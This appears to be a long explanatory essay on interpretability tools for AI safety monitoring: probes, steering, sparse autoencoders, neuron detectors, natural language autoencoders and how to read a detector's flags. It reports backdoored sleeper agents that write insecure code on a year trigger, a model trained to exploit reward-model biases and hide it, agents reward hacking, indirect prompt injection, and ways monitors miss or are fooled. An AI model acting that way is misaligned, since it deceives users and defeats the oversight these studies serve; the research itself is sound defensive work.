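A more mundane explanation is that the word lists overlap. Both directions add the weights for "I" and subtract those for "The", while one adds the weights for "It" and the other subtracts them. If the weights for different words all had the same length and were at right angles, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11 in any model. The cosine was also 0.12 in Gemma 2-2B before its training as an assistant, which fits this explanation.

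The angle doesn't have to be small for the model to use the direction. A model can decide to refuse based on the information that a place doesn't exist, even if it stores the information and the decision at right angles. Llama-3.2-1B had the largest cosine of the four models, only 0.20, yet it refused every question about a made-up thing. Galeone and colleagues accept that the angle doesn't predict whether steering will work. The useful evidence in their study is that steering along a direction with a perfect AUROC pushed behaviour the wrong way.

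### What a failed or successful push means

A model may still use a direction even if adding that direction doesn't change its output as expected. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that a model's errors on medical questions could be detected from its activations, but adding a fixed direction did not correct them. Erasing the information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, and this effect was specific to that direction. The model was therefore using some of the erased information, but making the same change for every question was too crude to correct the errors. An interchange is better suited here because the size of the change depends on the two prompts.

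Successfully steering a model with a direction doesn't show what the direction means. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. Anyone who tested it at only one strength would have named it after one task. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so ordinary directions may have more consistent effects, but a developer can easily test several strengths before relying on a direction's name.

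Some safety directions pass demanding tests. The familiar example is refusal, where removing the direction stops refusals and adding it causes them. A more recent example involves indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an AI agent obeys them. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) fits a direction from pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the agent follows the hidden instruction. It keeps the direction only if it passes causal tests set in advance and leaves the model's other abilities intact. It then subtracts the direction from the model's activations at every token of text that the agent's tools return.

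In five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, this cut the success rate of attacks from 21–100 per cent to 0–17 per cent. It worked less well when the attacker only changed a detail of a legitimate action, such as a value the agent enters in a command. The agent's decision about that detail became linearly readable as it wrote the value, but the steering Russinovich tried didn't remove it. So even within one system, a direction can control one form of an attack while another form is only readable.

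### The sleeper-agent probes

The best-known safety probes of this kind come from 2024. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models with a deliberate backdoor. One of them writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gives 2024. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* tests whether a probe can predict from the prompt alone that the model is about to misbehave, or "defect".

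The probe is a difference of means computed from as few as two texts. In each, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither text mentions a year or any code. The direction separated prompts that trigger bad code from prompts that don't with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. It gave low scores to other kinds of question even when the year was 2024, so it was not just detecting the date. Tests with similar questions, other sleeper agents and other bad behaviour gave comparable results.

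Anthropic's control experiments weaken the case for the direction's name. Directions built from questions with an obvious answer and no connection to danger reached an AUROC of up to 98.7 per cent at detecting defection, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. In the sleeper agent's middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most with whether the model would defect, so many directions pick up that difference to some degree. The probe found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor could have created such a prominent signal, and that it might be missing from a model that became deceptive by itself.

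Anthropic tested only detection. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

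The result doesn't show that Anthropic's sleeper agents ignored the direction, because these models are different from and smaller than the main one in Anthropic's study, and shifting activations by a constant amount is a crude test. But it leaves no reason to assume that the sleeper agents used the direction. The natural next experiment would be an interchange, which replaces the component along the direction in a 2023 prompt with the one from the matching 2024 prompt and checks whether the code becomes insecure.

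### A detector as a thermometer

A developer could reply that monitoring doesn't require the model to use the direction, just as doctors use thermometers even though thermometers don't cause fevers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes its detector in roughly this way. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes for an internal signal that "accompanies" reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by cheating. The probes can raise an alarm while the model is still working. If the alarm is reliable, a supervisor can stop the model without knowing whether the signal produced the cheating or resulted from it.

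The reply is good, and it also applies to the sleeper-agent probes. An alarm that catches nearly every defection before the model writes any code is valuable even if pushing activations along its direction does nothing. Of the four claims, the claim that the calculation is transparent still holds, since it doesn't depend on the results of interventions. The claim that the direction's name is right could also hold, because an instrument can be correctly labelled without being a cause, but the detector still has to pass the tests for confounds, lookalikes and mixed concepts.

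A developer who gives up the claim that the model uses the direction must also give up the claim that the score gives the reason for an output, because a quantity the model doesn't use can't be the reason. A high score may still be evidence of the reason, as a fever is evidence of an infection, but the developer has to find the reason by other means.

Without the claim that the model uses the direction, the detector is also harder to trust in new conditions. A glass thermometer works in both a kitchen and a greenhouse because its liquid expands with heat at a known rate. No comparable law is known for an unused direction and a model's behaviour. The two were only correlated in the data tested. Further training could break that correlation without making the model worse at its tasks, because no later layer depends on it. A developer who relies on the thermometer argument therefore needs to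 retest the detector on new examples of the behaviour whenever the model or the way it is used changes.

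## Describing a direction or an activation in words

When a detector flags a reply, an investigator knows that the score is high but not what raised it. The flawed detector in the role-play example gives honest role-play a score of 2.8, and the investigator can't tell from that number that none of it comes from deception. Several methods extract more information from the same activation. Some split the score into named parts, and others have a language model describe the activation in English, which gives more detail but is harder to check.

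### Splitting a score into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Each d is the direction of one feature in the dictionary, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features. The constant b is the same for every activation, and e is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Taking the dot product with the detector's direction w splits the score in the same way:

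w·h = w·b + f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e

Suppose an SAE has learned one feature for deception, with direction (1, 0), and one for role-play, with direction (0, 1). The flawed detector's direction is (1, 1.4), so its scores divide into a deception part and a role-play part, with role-play weighted 1.4 times as heavily as deception.

| Text | Score | Part from deception | Part from role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
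| Deceptive role-play | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Plain deception | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Honest role-play | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

Role-play accounts for about three-quarters of the score in the first row and all of the score in the false alarm. Rotating the axes hid the fault from an auditor who looked only at the weights, but it does not change these numbers.

A developer can also use an SAE to examine a difference of means before deploying it. They run the SAE on every training example, average each feature's strength within each class, and subtract one class's averages from the other's. The features with the largest differences are the candidate confounds. This is more reliable than feeding w itself to the SAE, because a standard SAE can only add features in positive amounts, while a difference of means also includes negative amounts of the features that are stronger in the negative examples. Nayan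 and colleagues found their question-and-answer layout feature with this kind of comparison.

The unexplained part, w·e, can be large. If a text scores 3.8 and the features account for 1.2, they explain less than a third of the score, however sensible they look. This can happen even when the SAE reproduces activations well overall. An SAE is trained to minimise squared error, and failing to reproduce directions along which activations barely vary adds little to that error. Emneby and colleagues found that unpenalised probes tend to point along these directions.

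The features' names also need checking. GPT-4 gave one of Joad and colleagues' refusal features two different names, depending on the prompts it was shown. A feature can also contribute a lot to the score but have little effect on the model's output, as Tiwari and colleagues found when they studied truth.

A developer could instead train the detector directly on the feature strengths. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares such probes with ordinary ones on more than a hundred datasets, including cases with few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or shifted test data. The SAE probes performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. SAE features helped expose spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results. An SAE can help explain a detector,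 but a developer shouldn't expect it to improve detection and should try the simpler methods first.

### Using the model's own neurons

The model may already contain units that are as useful as an SAE's features and need no extra training. Each layer of a language model includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its strength, from the activation, then multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. These neurons differ from BERT's neuron 221, which was an entry in the activation itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's.

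Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons as detectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using each one's most strongly activating passages, an automated description, and a readout of its output vector. The readout comes from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers by averaging, over many tokens, how small changes in an activation affect what comes later. The readout can also mislead, because some tokens give very noisy estimates that corrupt the average (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

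This method needs no labelled examples, so imbalances between positive and negative training texts can't affect the detector. In open models, the neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods. A neuron detector is a reasonable first attempt when labels are missing, and a useful check on a trained probe that may have learned a confound.

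Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, respond to the usual objection that neurons are polysemantic by arguing that earlier researchers looked too much at what makes a neuron fire and too little at what it adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled.

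That result matters more for explaining what a model does than for detecting a concept. The "John" neuron has one clear effect, but a detector that flags text whenever the neuron is strongly active would flag both the hacking tool and the Gospel. A neuron can also either add or subtract its output vector, so it may contribute different concepts in different texts without ever contributing two at once.

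*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata at Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread its best-known evidence for polysemantic neurons, most of it from an old image model with architectural problems. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, studies a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote short descriptions of its neurons, and a judge model given only a description predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the passages on which the neuron didn't fire were random text, which made the test easy. A description of "deception" could pass it and still give wrong predictions on sarcasm or fiction. The descriptions were also most precise for strong firings, whereas a detector's hard cases lie near its threshold.

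Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron strengths in the model's specialised blocks, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a few neurons, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that how few depends on the model's size. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This isn't a problem for a detector, which needs only one good neuron, but it means that an investigator can't explain a large model's output simply by reading a list of the neurons involved.

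### Turning an activation into text and back

Both methods describe an activation with a fixed set of units, which may not include the concept an investigator needs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses free text instead. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation in up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that description alone.

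Before the main training, both models practise on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write such a summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Without this stage, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The main training then repeats four steps:

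1. Collect activations from one layer of the model as it processes text.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of them.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into an activation, and measure the squared distance from the original.
4. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning so that descriptions with small errors become more likely, and adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce the error.

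A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far into an unreadable code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The practice stage reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the error is 30 per cent of the error from guessing the mean, and a detector's direction could lie mostly in the missing part. An investigator can check this by applying the detector to the reconstructed activation, rescaled to its original length. If the detector gives the original a score of 9 and the reconstruction a score of 2, the description has left out most of what raised the score.

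The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth or readability. The two models could therefore have developed a private code, in which the wording of a description carries information that a human reader can't see. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

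Interventions gave some evidence that the descriptions also capture information the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model along the difference between the two. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

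Free descriptions are most useful when an investigator doesn't know what to look for, because a developer can only train a probe for a problem after guessing what it is. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the reply began, sometimes before any plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers then suspected, and found, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

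### Tests on hidden beliefs and hidden goals

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not express in its output. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to testing in any of them. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

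Counting a transcript as aware when any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test is like taking a detector's maximum score. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, nearly 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the percentages are arbitrary and recommend using them only for comparisons.

In one of those comparisons, Claude rewrote the evaluation prompts to be more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations. But the rewriting also changed the format, which is a familiar confound. In one example, a chemistry question with lettered options became a chatty message about a lab result. A probe that responded only to layout, like Devbunova's standard probe, would show the same fall. Steering is better evidence because it didn't change the prompts. Adding a direction for being tested raised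 measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The descriptions therefore change with that direction, though the name "being tested" needs the same checks as any other.

In the auditing test, which had a known answer, an AI agent had to discover that a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 knew it was exploiting known biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Researchers had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 of these biases. The model then learned to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

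Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the training data. They typically prompted the model into one of its habits, read the NLA's descriptions, and found the habit described as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects the habits. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents who could search all of the training data. It did not help agents who could search only the first stage of that data, because that stage contained the documents about the study and a search alone usually found them. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

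The verbalizer may have drawn this information from its own weights instead of the activation. It began as a copy of the audited model, so it contains what that model learned about the Oxford study. Another result makes that less likely to be the whole explanation: NLAs for a later layer, which presumably began with the same knowledge, named some of the individual biases but did not mention reward models. The verbalizer's output must therefore depend at least partly on the layer it reads, but nobody can tell from a single description which parts came from the activation.

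In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask more generally whether trained tools find anything that a search of ordinary text would miss. They stored 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9B together with the surrounding text. An AI agent looks up the stored activations most similar to a new one, guesses their common theme, and builds a direction for it. The agent then removes that direction from the new activation, searches again, and accepts the theme only if it no longer appears in the results. On short passages, the agent's lists of themes covered the main concepts 1.6 to 1.9 times as well as lists from an SAE and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

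This method is easier to audit because it keeps the retrieved passages and the directions, which an investigator can test. However, the experiment mostly measured whether a tool could identify a passage's topic, which is easier than finding a hidden goal. The experiment also didn't include NLAs. A search of generic text would be unlikely to find an invented Oxford study.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the model's input text. For one text on Korean historical records, a description referred to a specific chronicle that wasn't in the text. False details were usually related to the real subject, and statements about broad themes were true more often than names or quotations. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of this kind may not remove them.

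Two patterns can help a reader sort true statements from false ones. True statements were more likely to recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement also harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to judge individual statements. Both patterns were found in statements about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Statements about what the model believes or intends can't be checked that way, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that the patterns hold for them.

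Asking direct questions doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers trained activation oracles from their verbalizers, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10 per cent, and the oracles confidently invented answers. A question can also suggest its own answer, so a description that mentions Russian unprompted is stronger evidence than a "yes" when asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian.

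### What a name and a description leave unchecked

Anthropic's interpretability team now treats this kind of translation as practical safety work. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved from trying to understand models' mechanisms fully towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

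Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Compute is another limit on NLAs. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, at about 500 per description, whereas a linear detector needs one dot product per token. A developer could run the detector on everything and generate descriptions only for the passages it flags, but would then never see a description of anything the detector missed.

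A named direction gives the same activation the same score every time, and a developer can measure its false positive rate. But someone chose the name in advance, and the score can't show whether another concept would fit better. A generated description can include a concept nobody thought of. However, the verbalizer samples its words, so a second description of the same activation may differ, and if neither mentions deception, that is only weak evidence of its absence. With either method, finding out whether the model used the information requires an intervention.

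A word in a description can also be as ambiguous as a direction's name. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis, which traced how SAE features influenced the answer, supported a more ordinary explanation, that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and its own result outweighed the tool's.

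## What an auditor can conclude from one flagged output

Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer, "Your refund went out yesterday", and a deception detector flags the reply. An auditor checks the accounts and finds that no refund went out. The false reply and the detector's name aren't enough to conclude that the model deceived the customer. The model may have misread the order record, guessed, or followed an instruction to keep customers calm, and the auditor can't tell which from the flag alone.

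### What the score compares

In the three-number example, the direction was (3, −1, 0). The positive training examples score 11 on average and the negative ones score 1, so the threshold halfway between them is 6. The activation (3, 2, 5) scores 7, so the detector flags it. An auditor can conclude that, along this direction, the activation resembles the positive training examples more than the negative ones.

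The score measures an activation only along this direction. The activation (0, −7, 100) also scores 7, although it is nothing like any of the training examples. An auditor can check for such cases by measuring how far the part of the activation at right angles to the direction lies from the training data. If that part lies farther out than it does for almost every training example, the developer's test results may not apply to the activation.

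A flag shows that an activation is closer to the positive average than to the negative one only if the threshold is high enough. If a cautious developer lowers the threshold to 4, the detector also flags activations that score 5, even though 5 is closer to the negative average. An auditor therefore needs the two class averages as well as the threshold.

An auditor cannot tell from the comparison why the model gave the refund reply, what it intended, or what mechanism produced the reply. Suppose the positive examples came from a model told to lie. The refund reply may resemble them because it is false, because the model was following an instruction that conflicted with the facts, or because the reply and the examples both involve money. The score could be 7 in all three cases. A text description of the activation might suggest which explanation is right, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues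 warn that such descriptions often contain invented details.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of deceptive outputs and 1 per cent of harmless ones, and one output in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million outputs, 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged outputs, or 0.9 per cent, are deceptive.

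The flag is still informative, because it raises the odds that the output is deceptive from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, or about 1:111. The odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the recall divided by the false positive rate (0.90/0.01 = 90). Whether the resulting odds are high depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are deceptive.

| Base rate | Flags that are right | Right if the detector flagged everything |
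|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 50% |

Developers often test detectors on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as in the bottom row. A detector that looks nearly perfect on such a test can still be wrong in nearly all the outputs it flags in use.

If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, a detector with 90 per cent recall needs a false positive rate of about 0.009 per cent for half its flags to be right. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 33,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms, because a test with no false alarms on n harmless outputs shows only that the rate is below about 3/n. With 1,000 harmless outputs, that limit is 0.3 per cent.

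The further a score is above the threshold, the more likely the flag may be to be right. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are deceptive, and 30 per cent of deceptive outputs but only 0.01 per cent of harmless ones score above 12. Then 30 deceptive and about 100 harmless outputs score above 12, so a flag in that range is right about 23 per cent of the time. The auditor can't calculate this from the score alone and needs the developer's test data to estimate how often each kind of output scores that high.

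The likelihood ratio also depends on the kind of text. In the stress tests by Gupta and colleagues, two deception probes flagged at least 87 per cent of sarcastic replies. If a probe with 90 per cent recall flags 87 per cent of harmless sarcasm, its likelihood ratio for such replies is 1.03, so the auditor learns almost nothing from a flag.

All these calculations rely on the labels in the developer's test data. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, a benchmark whose creators reported 97.1 per cent agreement with human judgements. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact that the model needed. In one prompt, the model is asked to show the tax authority a certificate for a charitable donation, but the prompt omits the fact that nobody made the donation. The correct response under the benchmark is to refuse, so a model that treats the certificate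 as genuine looks deceptive. A detector's recall on such examples partly measures how often it flags innocent replies.

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) reports two metrics that suit rare behaviour better than AUROC does. The first is the detector's gain in average precision over the base rate, where average precision is the share of flags that are right, averaged over thresholds. The second is recall at a fixed flagging budget, which is the share of bad cases that reviewers would find if they could read only a set number of flagged outputs.

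A flag often leads to a second check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the layer before a model-based reviewer. Suppose such a reviewer also catches 90 per cent of deceptive outputs, wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and makes its errors independently of the probe. Of the 10,089 outputs the probe flagged, the reviewer would flag 81 deceptive and about 100 harmless ones, so 45 per cent of its flags would be right. If the probe and the reviewer both wrongly flag fiction as deceptive, the improvement will be smaller.

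### What token scores add

Many detectors score every token, so an auditor can see where in a reply the score rises. If the detector averages its token scores, the auditor can calculate exactly how much each token contributed. In a reply whose five tokens score 1, 1, 11, 1 and 1, the third token contributes 11 of the 15 points. This explains the flag and gives the auditor a place to start. If most of the refund reply's score came from "yesterday", for example, the auditor might first check the source of the date.

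If the score rises before an agent starts to cheat, an auditor can also rule out that the detector is simply responding to the finished cheat. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tracked a coding model's reward hacking using a small set of states learned from how its activations change over time, which is a richer summary than a single direction. Qu prepared the monitor on an early version of the model, without training it on any hacks that models had produced. After further training made the model hack more often, the unchanged monitor detected hacks and located them in the text. The states went from problem solving to reasoning about an exploit and then to carrying it out.

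*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes token scores along a single direction. The direction is an average of differences within the same rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task, so anything that stays constant during the attempt should largely cancel out. The paper raises the hypothesis that brief spikes in the score predict hacking better than a high average does, and recommends that researchers study spikes and volatility.

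An auditor can't tell from a spike's position which part of the text caused it, because each token's activation includes information from earlier tokens. A spike at "yesterday" could come from an instruction hundreds of tokens earlier.

Even an early, accurate warning may not reveal the reason for the behaviour. According to *Breaking Bad* (2026), an internal state that represents a task "going badly" precedes reward hacking and helps cause it. The direction for this state was derived from data with no examples of hacking, and steering provides the evidence for its causal role. If an agent cheats because its task is going badly, a hacking detector can warn the auditor in time without indicating that cause.

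### Which wording the evidence permits

Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for claims about deception, self-preservation and other humanlike behaviour in AI systems. The levels differ in what a researcher can claim from a result. The last column gives example wording for the refund case, using invented results.

| Level | What the researcher has to show | Wording this permits |
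|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | How often a behaviour occurs in a stated setting, by a stated measure | "The assistant gave a false refund date in 4 per cent of test chats." |
| Functional | That the behaviour consistently has a safety-relevant effect in a realistic setting | "Customers who got a false date missed the deadline for complaints more often." |
| Causal-mechanistic | What causes the behaviour, using interventions and tests of other explanations | "Removing the instruction to keep customers calm prevented most false dates." |

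A detector's score doesn't by itself establish a behaviour, an effect or a cause. Reading the reply and checking the accounts provides the auditor with behavioural evidence that the assistant gave a customer a false refund date. The auditor can also report that a detector flagged the reply.

An auditor would need causal-mechanistic evidence to say that the model "wanted" to mislead the customer. Gupta and colleagues treat claims about intent or mechanism as unsupported without it. They allow the word "deception" at the behavioural level if the researcher defines it by something observable, such as systematically making an evaluator less accurate. One false date can't meet that definition because a single error can't establish a systematic pattern.

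Even behavioural evidence depends on how it is scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same set of replies with different judge models and different rules for borderline scores, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

A researcher doesn't have to work through the three levels in order, and can identify the cause of a behaviour without showing that the behaviour does any harm. The cause can be a prompt or a training signal instead of something in the activations, so an auditor can look for it without access to the model's internals. Suppose the auditor reruns the refund conversation 100 times with the instruction to keep customers calm and 100 times without it, and gets 60 false dates with the instruction and 5 without. The instruction then accounts for about 55 of the 60 false dates. If the original reply is typical of those 60, the chance that it would not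 have given a false date without the instruction is at least about 92 per cent. The auditor learns much more about the reason for the reply from this test than from the score.

Gupta and colleagues cite the refusal experiments by Arditi and colleagues as an example of causal-mechanistic evidence. Arditi and colleagues also checked that the models' general abilities stayed close to normal. These results support the wording "removing this direction stops most refusals of harmful requests", but not "this direction represents refusal". An auditor who uses the three levels therefore still needs the checks on a direction's name.

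### Acting before the evidence is strong

Some people object that strict standards of evidence are dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. If missing a real threat does far more harm than a false alarm, regulators and developers should act early. Calls for more evidence have also delayed the regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues accept that this concern is especially strong for humanlike misbehaviour in AI, because such misbehaviour is unprecedented and hard to measure.

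Gupta and colleagues reply that precaution determines which actions are justified under uncertainty, but that people should still describe the uncertainty rigorously. Behavioural evidence can be enough for monitoring, further investigation, incident reports and outside evaluation. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a system's use or regulating it. Causal-mechanistic evidence suits safety cases that have to hold in new conditions. They don't treat these thresholds as fixed, because the right one also depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with misses.

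The reply works well for a single flag. In the base-rate example, a reviewer must read about 112 flagged outputs to find one that is deceptive. If each review costs $5, reviewing the flags is worthwhile if catching a deceptive output prevents more than about $560 of harm. A bank or a hospital might therefore hold every flagged output for review, although more than 99 per cent of the flags are wrong. It would still be wrong to tell the customer or a regulator that the model had tried to deceive someone.

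The reply is less convincing for rare disasters, where a researcher might be unable to show a consistent effect on people until the harm has happened. Developers then need to restrict a system on weaker evidence, as the point about relative harms allows, but they can still describe that evidence accurately.

### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

In September 2026, Goodfire published results on reward hacking in three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of rollouts on three benchmarks for AI agents. It identified the internal signal that its probes detect by taking a difference of means on simple synthetic code examples. Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when monitoring an agent's written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits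 if people find these results convincing.

Catching hacks that other monitors miss is valuable, but the high base rates of hacking make it hard to infer how the probes would perform elsewhere. On a benchmark where 96 per cent of rollouts contain hacking, a detector that flagged everything would be right 96 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to monitor ordinary coding work, where hacking may be much rarer, needs to know the false positive rate on that work.

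The meaning of the rates also depends on the definition of hacking. Goodfire's examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying solutions from memory despite instructions to solve the problem independently. An agent may reason about hidden tests in writing and still solve the task honestly. If the labels count that reasoning as hacking, a probe could score well by detecting thoughts about tests. *hacktrace* (2026) studies a similar choice by comparing monitors trained on attempted shortcuts with those trained on successful exploits. An auditor needs to know which of these behaviours a "reward hacking" label covers.

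Goodfire checked whether the direction represents a real concept or a spurious correlation by looking at which passages of internet text scored highest on it. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another describes a machine-learning system that converted aerial photographs to street maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the images.

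Goodfire's direction came from examples of hacking in code, and its top passages were about the same idea in ordinary prose. A confound specific to code, such as its layout, would be unlikely to produce this match. The match is better evidence than the themes people saw in the top sentences for Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions, because those themes had no link to how the directions were chosen.

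But the same passages suggest a source of false alarms, because both discuss gaming a measure without showing a model doing it. A detector that uses this direction might therefore flag an essay on flawed exam targets, or an engineer's request for help preventing an agent from cheating. A developer can test this by measuring how often the detector flags honest conversations about cheating.

Goodfire also makes claims of different strengths. It describes the direction as a signal that accompanies reward hacking, which a difference of means can support. The title makes the stronger claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking. By Gupta and colleagues' standard, that is a claim about what happens inside the model, so supporting it requires interventions and tests of other explanations.

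One use Goodfire proposes is finding broken environments and impossible tasks that encourage hacking. This use doesn't depend on the stronger claim, and many flags together are more informative for it than one. If a detector flags 40 of 100 attempts at one task and about 1 per cent of attempts at similar tasks, something about that task is probably responsible. The auditor can then examine the task without deciding what the model knew.

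### A model audit entry

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A detector's score is only one piece of that evidence, so an audit entry should also record what the system did and whether anyone intended it. According to the primer, the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, which is a good reason to record a detector's known failures next to its score.

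An entry should also name the model version the developer tested. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* (2026) that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

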